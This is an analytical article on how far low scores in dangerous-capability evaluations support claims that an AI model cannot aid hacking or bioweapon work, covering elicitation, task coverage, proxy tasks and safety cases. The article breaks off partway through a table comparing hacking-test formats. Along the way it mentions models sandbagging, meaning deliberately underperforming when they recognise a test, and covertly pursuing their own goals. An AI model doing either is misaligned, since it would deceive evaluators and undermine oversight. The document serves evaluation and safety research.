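# Task Coverage and the Reliability of Low Scores in Tests of Hazardous AI Capabilities

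## What a low score on a hazardous task is meant to show

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. AI companies run them before releasing a new model, and some governments run their own. When a model does badly, its developer may take the result as evidence that the model cannot cause the harm in question. How well the score supports that conclusion depends on which tasks the testers chose, how often they ran them and how hard they tried to get the model to perform well.

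Google had to make such a judgment about Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of hacking challenges. The older set included 12 hard challenges, each built around a single difficult step of an attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, up from 6 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Google had expected models to outgrow this set and had worked with an outside partner to write 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. It ran 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13. Google read this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was still below the level of hacking ability that its policy treats as a severe risk, and it released the model with safeguards against misuse.

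AI models increasingly score zero only on newly written tests. The Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in July 2026 that models' hacking skills were outgrowing the existing ways of measuring them.

### Suites, proxies, thresholds and elicitation

An evaluation suite consists of a set of tasks, the rules for scoring them, and the conditions under which the model works, such as its tools and number of attempts. Most tasks in a suite that tests hazardous capabilities are proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable substitutes for tasks that nobody could responsibly try. Developers can't let a model attack a real hospital network, for example, so Google uses simulated challenges as a proxy for "uplift", the extra help that an attacker would get from the model.

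In biology the proxies are often further from the harm. Google asks its models multiple-choice questions, among other tests, and describes the knowledge in them as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm. If that is right, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model without the knowledge could not help much, while a model with all of it might still be useless in a laboratory. But not every proxy measures something necessary. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares two easily confused biological skills, finding errors that someone has added to a published laboratory protocol and helping a user work out why an experiment failed. The skills may overlap, but a test of one is not direct evidence about the other, and a model could presumably be poor at the first and decent at the second.

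Developers compare the scores with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its members have published policies naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds can be challenging. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly earlier, to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for hacking because of the 11 challenges it solved, so the judgment that it had not reached the critical level depended heavily on its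 score of zero on the newer set.

Under the framework, a model below every threshold is acceptable because "it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the risk scenarios. This is an inability argument, the claim that a model is acceptably safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. A developer can make this argument in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

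An inability argument must rest on the model's best performance, which a model does not show by default. Elicitation means bringing out that performance through better prompts, tools, more computation or further training. Under-elicitation is the shortfall that results when testers do too little of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what developers disclose, records several common methods. Testers may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety mitigations. They may count a hacking challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, or take the consensus of 32 answers to a multiple-choice question.

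In one of the cases that used a helpful-only model, the institute found no mention of fine-tuning for the domain or the task. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples, called the tuning data. It can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Testers who use it have to test the model on tasks kept out of the tuning data (held-out tasks), or they will measure how well the model remembers the examples.

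### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Google's word "possess" covers more than a test observes. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes possessing a capability from exhibiting it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task, which can depend heavily on the prompt's wording and format. A model *possesses* a capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. The paper's example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt telling the model to answer as a professional translator would is reasonable, but one containing a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

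The difficulty with absence follows from the word "some". To show that a model possesses a capability, a tester needs one prompt that works. To show that it does not, the tester would have to establish that every reasonable prompt fails, and nobody can try them all. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from a developer or an auditor if a working prompt exists and that party does not know it. From the tester's chair, a hidden capability and a missing one can produce the same score. (To study the difference, Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models, which perform well only when a password is in the prompt, and checked whether fine-tuning could recover the ability without it.)

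The definition is also narrower than a safety argument may need. It covers what a person could get from the model through prompts, but not abilities that a little fine-tuning would easily add. That may be enough when users can reach the model only through a company's servers and can't train it, but not when anyone can download the weights, because a user could then add abilities that no prompt would have drawn out. Google similarly says in its framework that evaluations need to be conservative, because other actors may put far more effort into elicitation than the company puts into its own risk assessment.

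### Why success and failure carry different weight

A single success shows that a model can do the task it was tested on. If Gemini 3 Pro had completed one of the 13 simulated attacks in only one of 200 attempts, that would have shown it could do so with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget, despite the other 199 failures. Testers still have to check that a success is real. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 older challenges through an unintended shortcut, and Google counted them only after its experts had read the transcripts and judged that the model could probably have solved them the intended way. A success on one task also proves little about other tasks. Batalis points out that many people who cannot name the capital of Laos will pick Vientiane from a list of four cities.

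A failure alone does not support a general conclusion. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets out three conditions for drawing conclusions from red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. The test must have enough trials to tell a real difference from noise, its inputs must represent those the model will meet in use, and the result must generalize beyond the particular items in the test. Kaur adds that the measured rate of harm depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as the model, so the rate can change while the model stays the same.

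Kaur's algebra makes the asymmetry fairly exact. Kaur compares a model of elevated risk with one of acceptable risk, but the same formula works for a model that has an ability and one that lacks it. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the whole test produces a success if the model has the ability, and *q*₀ the probability that it produces an apparent success if the model lacks it. Then:

- a failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀);
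- a success multiplies them by *q*₁/*q*₀.

Suppose a weak test would detect an able model only 10% of the time and would wrongly credit an unable one 0.1% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that the model is able by 100. A failure multiplies them by about 0.9, so a tester who started at even odds learns almost nothing. With a strong test, which would detect an able model 90% of the time, a failure cuts the odds to about a tenth. Failure can therefore be good evidence of inability, but only if an able model would probably have succeeded, and a tester can't tell that from the score alone.

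Kaur argues against treating clean results as worthless. If a kind of harm turns up in 1% of outputs from the riskier of two models, and half as often from the other, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output would. If the riskier model's rate is one in 10,000, and the other's is still half that, the single harmful output carries about 26 times as much evidence as the clean result. The hazards that most worry developers are probably closer to the rarer case, though Kaur notes that nobody has good base rates for them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

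### What else could explain the score

Anything that would make an able model fail lowers *q*₁ and weakens the inference. When a model scores near zero, these are the explanations to consider:

1. The model lacks the ability. This is the conclusion that an inability argument needs.
2. The tasks missed the ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards fail, mentions tests that leave out relevant abilities, and tests that assess components one at a time when the serious behavior comes from their combination.
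3. The testers ran too few tasks or attempts. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) concerns damage that AI agents cause, which turns up in some runs of a task and not in others, so that an audit with one run per task can miss it. A rare success can slip past a tester in the same way.
4. The test conditions held the model back. It may have had too little time, or lacked a tool that a real user would connect to it.
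5. The elicitation was too weak or too narrow. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which shows how small a change in the prompt can matter. Fine-tuning can fall short too. Training by trial and error may never hit on the good behavior that it is supposed to reinforce, and training on a few demonstrations may not carry over to other problems.
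6. The model refused, or performed below its ability. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge and refusal separately because a model may know hazardous facts and still decline to give them. A model may also do badly on purpose because it has recognized a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" its own heading in the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

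Several of these can be true at once, and some are easier to check than others. A matched harmless task can help check for refusal. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, pairs each of its 212 risky tasks with a "capability twin" that keeps the workflow but removes the adversarial element. In one risky task, a failing check blocks a code merge, while in its twin the check passes. The benchmark's main safety measure uses only tasks whose twins the agent completed in all four runs, so an agent gets no credit for avoiding harm just because it couldn't do the task. The same comparison could help explain a low score on a hazardous task, since a model that does well on the harmless twin is less likely to have failed for lack of the underlying skill. The comparison is less useful when the dangerous part of a task is also the hard part, because removing the danger also removes the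 difficulty.

Some explanations for Gemini 3 Pro's zero out of 13 look weak. The model had at least 10 attempts at each challenge, so one unlucky run cannot be the cause. Refusal also seems improbable, because the same model solved 11 of the 12 older hacking challenges. The scoring rule is a stronger reason for doubt. A model that completed every stage of an attack except one would get the same zero as a model that completed none. Yet Google says the tests aim to estimate how much the model reduces attackers' costs, and that even partial automation of the key skills could reduce them. A human attacker could supply the missing stage. Google's experts reviewed the results before they decided, and they may well have looked at partial progress, but the published figure counts only complete attacks.

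### Coverage and representativeness

A suite's coverage and representativeness affect whether its tasks could have missed the ability. Coverage is the share of a capability's skills, routes to harm and difficulty levels that the suite tests. Representativeness is how closely the mix and content of the tasks match the real activity.

Suppose a driving test takes place only on dry roads. Its coverage has a gap because it never includes rain or ice, but it is still representative for a candidate who will drive in a desert town, where nearly all driving is on dry roads. A test that gave ten minutes each to rain, ice, fog and hairpin bends would have much wider coverage, but it would not represent anyone's ordinary driving. The desert case is the problem for hazardous capabilities, because a suite could match typical use of a model almost perfectly and still contain nothing like the rare use that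 does the harm.

Someone who cannot keep a car in its lane on a dry road will not manage it on ice, so if they fail a driving test in dry weather, it hardly matters that the test left out icy roads. Google reasons in roughly this way about AI research. It used tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that each take a person several hours. It acknowledges that these tasks are a narrow subset of what AI researchers do, but concludes that a model is unlikely to speed up AI progress much as long as scores on them stay low. This reasoning holds if the wider job depends on the skills in the subset.

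A low score does not show that a model lacks a hazardous capability if the model could achieve the same result without the skills tested. Suppose a driving test uses only cars with a manual gearbox. A candidate who learned on an automatic may stall at every junction and score zero, yet still be able to drive an automatic without trouble.

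## The argument from failed tasks to inability

Companies often publish test scores and a verdict without explaining how the scores support the verdict. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) spells out that reasoning for cyberattacks. The template breaks each claim into narrower ones until a test result can support them directly. Goemans and colleagues call it a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could be false, which would leave the conclusion unsupported.

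### From the objective to a test score

The argument runs from the top of the tree to the bottom in five stages:

1. The objective is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template puts no number on "unacceptable", because its creators think nobody can yet evaluate numerical risk thresholds reliably.
2. Risk models describe an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.
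3. Proxy tasks turn the scenario into something gradable. Here they are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and the other exploiting them, and each has a pass mark tied to what attackers of different skill can do.
4. Test set-ups fix how the model works on the tasks. It may work alone or with hints from an evaluator, or human participants may use it as an assistant.
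5. Results complete the argument. The model did not beat the apprentice's baseline, reviewers found no material errors, and the testers can argue that they did not under-elicit it.

The tree splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones between the objective and the risk models. Only the conventional branch leads to tests, because nobody can write a task for an attack that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the developer promises to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. So even a perfect set of failed tasks would support only part of the objective. The rest depends on these promises, which are weakest for models with downloadable weights because a developer cannot recall released weights.

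### Two moves and their side-claims

Nearly every step down the tree is either a decomposition or a substitution. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into parts. For example, the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it poses none in scenario A, none in scenario B, and so on. This depends mainly on coverage, since it works only if the list of scenarios is complete, but the acceptable risks must also not add up to an unacceptable one. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails this suite of tasks", which is fair only if the suite and the test conditions are representative of the real activity.

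Goemans and colleagues write these dependencies into the tree as side-claims. The main ones on the way to a test result are these:

| Where it sits | What the side-claim asserts | Support in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | Conventional and novel attacks make up all cyberattacks | None (assumed) |
| Risk models | The developer chose the right scenarios to check | Outside risk modelling or outside validation |
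| Proxy tasks | Scores below the pass marks mean the scenario is of no concern | Experiments with people and expert estimates |
| Adequacy of the proxies | The choice of tasks and the pass marks are all that matters | None (assumed) |
| Test set-ups | The chosen set-ups address the scenario | Expert input |
| Elicitation | Weak effort and sandbagging are the only key causes of under-elicitation | None (assumed) |

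The side-claims about risk models and test set-ups concern coverage, while the one about proxy tasks mainly concerns representativeness, because the tasks have to reflect real-world conditions. All three come with a suggestion for evidence, but that evidence may be hard to get. Some attack methods are secret for reasons of national security, so a developer's list of scenarios may have gaps that only a government could fill. Outside validation is not routine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for third-party validation of its risk models, because an internal group reviews and approves them. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers also have a commercial reason to pick tasks that their model does badly on.

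Of the three bare assumptions, the one about types of attack is true by definition, since "novel" means not conventional. The other two are not, and the template itself gives reasons to doubt them. It warns that skills may interact, so that combined scores miss some of a model's real ability. The way testers combine scores therefore matters, as well as the choice of tasks and the pass marks. The template also defines weak effort as falling short of what the attacker could foreseeably do to elicit the model's abilities. A new technique that nobody foresaw would make the test result too low without any weak effort in this sense or any sandbagging.

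### When failure on the easiest scenario carries over

No developer could test every combination of attacker, attack and target. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose checking at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If an AI model cannot enable even those, they consider it unlikely that there is "another area of high concern".

The shortcut is sound when every harder scenario requires all the skills of the easy one and more, as driving on icy roads does compared with driving on dry ones. But someone has to rank the scenarios, and what looks easy to a person may not be easy for a model. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated attacks used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one with 32 steps through a corporate network and the other with 7 steps against an industrial control system.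 Models completed the 32-step attack first. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the first model to complete the 7-step attack did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10. A tester who had used the 7-step attack as the easy case would have seen only zeros from models that could already complete the 32-step one. However, the number of steps is a crude guide to difficulty, and a specialist might have ranked the industrial attack as harder from the start.

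Ranking tasks correctly by difficulty within each skill is not enough when a model's skills are uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that models' abilities to find vulnerabilities and to write exploits for them advance at different rates. It cites an external analysis that put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, while its lead in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. For a model like that, failure on easy discovery tasks would be weak evidence that it would fail hard exploitation tasks. The shortcut therefore needs a separate easiest case for each independent skill.

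How much help an attacker needs from the model also depends on the attacker's own skill. A novice needs the model to supply almost everything, while an expert may need help with only one slow part of the job. So a model could fail to turn a data analyst into an apprentice and still be quite useful to a professional, even though the professional's attack is more sophisticated. For a safety argument, the easiest scenario is the one that requires the least help from the model, and it may involve a very capable attacker. Under the template's definition, a model that let the same attackers strike more often without making any of them more skilled would not provide "uplift". Goemans and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

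The shortcut does not help once a model passes the easy cases, because the developer must then rule out the harder scenarios one at a time. The strongest current models have probably reached that point in hacking. The title of *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, contradicts the template's example claim. The paper's results suggest that capture-the-flag challenges may be approaching saturation, and the paper recommends tests with active defenders.

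### Steps and routes

Whether failing one task is enough to show that a model can't carry out an attack depends on how the parts of the attack fit together. For example, an attacker might have to complete all three of these steps: get into a network, move through it, and disrupt something. The attacker could complete the first step by either tricking an employee or exploiting a software flaw.

The attack requires moving through the network, so a model that cannot do that will fail. But a model that cannot exploit software flaws might still get in by tricking an employee. To show that a model cannot carry out the attack, the tester has to rule out both ways in or find a step that every route requires and the model cannot do.

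Anterola and colleagues give formulas for the chance that an attack succeeds. Let *t* be the chance that the model tricks an employee and *v* the chance that it exploits a flaw. If the two are independent, the model's chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *v*). For steps joined by "and", the formula multiplies the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose the model never exploits a flaw but tricks an employee 30% of the time. Once in, it moves through the network 50% of the time, and it causes disruption in 40% of those cases. The whole attack then succeeds in 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6% of attempts, but a suite that tested only the exploitation of flaws would give this model a zero.

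An analyst who leaves a route out of the diagram, or marks a step as necessary when attackers can skip it, may declare a dangerous model safe. Leaving out a necessary step makes the analyst overestimate the danger, which does not weaken an argument that the model is incapable. A step also counts as skipped if a person does it instead of the model, so a step can be necessary for a model working alone but unnecessary for one with a skilled user.

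The template is a little ambiguous about whether the scenario requires both finding and exploiting a vulnerability. It calls the proxy tasks adequate if failing "in either task suite" means that the scenario is of no concern, which treats both steps as necessary, but elsewhere it describes the scenario as finding *or* exploiting vulnerabilities. An attacker can exploit a flaw that someone else has already published, so exploitation alone may be enough, and failing the discovery suite does not show that a model is safe.

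A pass-or-fail score also doesn't capture how well a step in a real attack is done. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the example of reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target. In some scenarios this step arguably cannot fail, yet its quality varies a great deal and affects every later step. A model that produced much better reconnaissance would show no improvement on a pass-or-fail measure of that step, because attackers already passed without it. The benefit would appear in later steps, and a test of separate steps could miss it.

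Testing the whole chain avoids this problem, but a model can complete much of the chain and still score zero. On AISI's 32-step attack, Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average in February 2026 and finished none of its 10 attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished 2 of 10. To use a zero like the earlier model's in an inability argument, testers need to know where the attempts stopped. If they all stopped at the same step, that step may be beyond the model. If they stopped at different steps, the model may just be unreliable, and an attacker who kept trying might succeed.

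*CyScenarioBench*, a test from the security company Irregular, is based on the observation that models often do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own errors. Planning and recovery are in effect further necessary steps, so failure at either can also support a claim of inability. But it supports only the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack alone, since a human attacker could do the planning.

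### Complete lists and necessary proxies

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning in a more general form. Testers draw a graph of capabilities, with arrows showing which ones depend on or influence others. They define tasks for the capabilities, run them, and combine the results into a probability that the model has the capability at the top of the graph. In practice, testers usually don't draw the graph or state the probabilities.

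A low score supports a claim of inability only if the graph includes every capability that could lead to the harm. Developers can bring in varied experts and keep updating the graph, but Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed procedure for ensuring it is complete. The suite must also test every capability in the graph, or the testers must be confident that poor results on the existing tests are "highly predictive" of poor results on the missing ones.

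This fallback is more realistic than testing everything, and testers can partly check it by setting some existing tasks aside and seeing whether scores on the others predict the results. But this check covers only tasks that someone thought of and managed to build. Other tasks may be missing because they are unusual, or slow or dangerous to build, and prediction from ordinary tasks seems most likely to fail in these cases.

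Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set a stricter condition for each proxy. Being able to pass the proxy must be *necessary* for doing the dangerous task, so that a model that fails the proxy cannot do the dangerous task either. If a model could do the dangerous task another way, failing the proxy is not a strong argument for safety.

Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as ones on which performance correlates with the capability of interest, but the conclusion they want to draw from failure requires something closer to necessity. Skill with a manual gearbox may correlate with good driving in general, but a candidate who drives only automatics can drive well without it. In terms of Kaur's formula, an able model is certain to pass a strictly necessary proxy if the test is run well, so failure rules the ability out, whereas failure on a proxy that merely correlates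 with the ability only makes the ability less likely.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the condition for misuse by people, if testers understand the routes to harm as well as attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes that need no skill at the proxy. AISI describes a model that found an unexpected route by chaining five steps into an attack its engineers called unintuitive and unlikely to come up in routine review. The same difficulty affects "precursor" tests, which are meant to give early warning about future models. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with a hidden back door, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet rigorously show which abilities must come first. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions. Without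 that defence, they think nobody should infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

A safety case published by Google DeepMind shows how a claim of necessity can be wrong. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because that would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and awareness of its own situation. If both were necessary, a model that lacked either would be safe. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for severe harm that had happened without such stealth. They found the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

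These accidents show that a single change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, which is enough to put the claim of necessity in doubt, though they do not show how likely a deliberate version would be. The reviewers also judged the test results separately from the theory. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in ways that matter in deployment. The verdicts differ largely because the tests used tasks as a substitute for actual deployment.

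### How much confidence is left

If each link in the argument is uncertain, the doubts accumulate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify this for a small part of the cyber template that deals with the response to novel attacks. They expanded it into seven components, including the side-claims, and multiplied the probabilities, assuming that the components were independent and that all seven had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 48%.

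Multiplying assumes the doubts are unrelated. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a minimum for the overall confidence that holds however the claims depend on each other. For a target of 95%, it requires almost the same 99.3% confidence in each claim. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

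They also used 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely the template's listed objections were to hold. The panel gave a 66% chance that evaluators would choose tasks badly under pressure and a 68% chance that combined scores would miss real capabilities. These figures deserve little weight. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, which suggests that the panel barely distinguished between the objections. Repeated runs agreed closely, but this shows only that the procedure is repeatable.

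The arithmetic is more useful, but it gives a careful developer who spells out more assumptions a lower number than a careless one who hides them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that the totals are unreliable as absolute measures, and see more value in using them to find the weakest parts of a case. They also suggest that confidence could rise if several different arguments supported the same claim.

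Testers can argue that a model is unable to carry out an attack by showing that it lacks a skill the attack needs. Suppose an attack needs two skills, and testers are 90% sure that a model lacks the first and 90% sure that it lacks the second. If errors in the two findings are independent, the chance that the model has both skills is 1%. If the same mistake could explain both failures, such as a poor prompt or a missing tool used in both tests, the chance could be as high as 10%. A second failure therefore strengthens the argument most when different testers find it using different methods.

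## How well a set of tasks covers a hazardous capability

To show that a model lacks a necessary skill, testers need tasks that cover the skill in every form an attacker could use. Educational testers call this *content validity*, which means that a test's questions represent all the important parts of what the testers want to measure. A school mathematics exam with only algebra questions has poor content validity, however good the questions are.

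The psychologist Samuel Messick distinguished two ways a test can go wrong. *Construct underrepresentation* means the test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means the scores partly reflect something else, as when a pupil who can do the sum gets it wrong because the wording is difficult. Either problem can give a capable model a low score.

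Lee Cronbach, another founder of the theory, argued that testers validate an interpretation of the scores, not the test itself. A set of biology questions might work well for ranking models but still be a poor basis for concluding that none of them could help make a weapon.

Exam boards guard against underrepresentation with a *test blueprint*, a grid they draw up before anyone writes a question. The rows are usually parts of the subject and the columns are kinds of skill, and the board decides how many questions each cell gets. A blueprint for a driving test might have rows for town streets, country roads and motorways, and columns for steering, observation and reacting to hazards. If nobody has written a task for reacting to hazards on motorways, the empty cell makes the gap easy to see.

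It is better to put enough tasks in every cell that could be part of a route to harm, and to report each cell separately. Weighting tasks by how often they come up in the job, as an ordinary exam does, would be a mistake because harmful uses are rare. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, five in each of 20 cells, and a model solves five of them. If the successes fall in five different cells, the model is probably weak and erratic, but if they all fall in one, it has mastered a skill that may be the only one a skilled attacker was missing. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, a practitioners' guide by Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), treats the danger of a 5% success rate as dependent on the particular threat.

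### How benchmark builders choose their tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 experts selected the 445 that qualified and answered 21 questions about each. A second reviewer also coded 46 of the articles, and agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are somewhat rough.

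In 12.3% of the articles, the builders took all their tasks from material that was easy to get, a practice called convenience sampling. In another 27.0%, they did this for some of their tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so good results would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. In about 55% of the articles, the builders did at least some targeted sampling, in which they define the range of possible tasks and choose deliberately within it, much as a blueprint requires. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

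These were academic benchmarks on many subjects, and developers' private suites may be better or worse. But people who build tests in hazardous fields are also strongly tempted to choose convenient tasks, since hacking contests publish many ready-made challenges that a computer can score.

Gaps in coverage would matter less if a model's abilities rose and fell together, because failure on the tested tasks would then predict failure on the missing ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their creators said they measured. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order (*convergent validity*) and agree less with benchmarks of other concepts (*discriminant validity*).

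The capability benchmarks often failed the second requirement. Rankings on two benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on two benchmarks of the same capability. Safety benchmarks of the same concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept.

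The result for capabilities is some evidence that a low score in one area predicts low scores in others, but it is weaker than it looks. The open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat small ones at nearly everything, so their rankings would agree even if particular models had odd strengths. A safety argument has to account for a model with an odd strength, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on code or biology. Rankings also don't show how well the models perform. Two tests can produce the same ranking even if the best model scores 90% on one and 5% on the other. Desai and colleagues also used only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, which excludes most realistic hacking.

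### A coverage table for biology

Developers' biology tests include ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and TroubleshootingBench. In ProtocolQA, a model sees the outcome of a flawed laboratory protocol and picks the change that would fix it. The VCT covers practical troubleshooting in virology. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open coding model from Meta, used 82 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA and the 101 of the VCT's 322 questions that need no images. TroubleshootingBench, from OpenAI, has 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work, with three short-answer questions on each.

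The table below places the three tests in a blueprint. Its rows follow a laboratory trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial included standard methods and virus production, but not obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or combining the steps into one project. The placement is approximate because the tests' questions are not sorted by stage.

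| Stage | Recall | Protocol troubleshooting | Planning | Hands-on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and laboratory set-up | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Standard laboratory methods | Empty | ProtocolQA: 82 questions, expert baseline 54%. TroubleshootingBench: 156 questions, expert baseline 36.4% | Empty | Empty |
| Virus production | Empty | VCT: 101 text-only questions, expert baseline 22.2% | Empty | Empty |
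| Combining the steps | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The three tests contain more than 300 questions in total but fill only two of the table's 16 cells. They amount to one or two *task families*, groups of tasks that require much the same skill, so results within a family tend to rise and fall together. Other tests would fill more of the table. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical knowledge, could go under recall, and Long-Form Virology, a design exercise, could go under planning. Trials with people can cover some of the hands-on column.

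Empty cells matter more when the attacker is skilled. A trained biologist may want the model only for planning, which these tests don't score. A novice whose model cannot troubleshoot a failed experiment will probably get stuck, even if the model can help with planning. Low scores on all three are therefore fairly good evidence about the risk from novices, but much weaker evidence about experts.

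The expert baselines also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's 54% for ProtocolQA comes from a version with free-text answers, so it does not apply directly to the multiple-choice questions. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, not an average one. The VCT figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026). Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

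The scoring rule explains much of the experts' low score of 22%. Each question has between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get a five-statement question fully right 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and a ten-statement question 11% of the time. So a model could score well below the experts and still give a user mostly correct advice.

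A model can also match experts' scores without being a virologist in any ordinary sense. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* reports that its coding model scored about the same as the expert baselines on the VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but no better than other open models. An expert baseline is a useful reference point, but someone still has to show that models scoring below it are harmless.

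### Hacking contests and simulated networks

Cyber suites come in two main types. Capture-the-flag contests consist of many separate puzzles, while a multi-step range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. They leave different gaps:

| Part of an attack | Capture-the-flag contest | Multi-step range |
|---|---|---|
| Separate technical skills | Many tasks | Only skills that the planned attack needs |
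| Moving between machines | Rarely | Yes |
| Planning and recovering from errors | A little | Yes |
| Avoiding active defenders | Rarely | Only if the builders include them |

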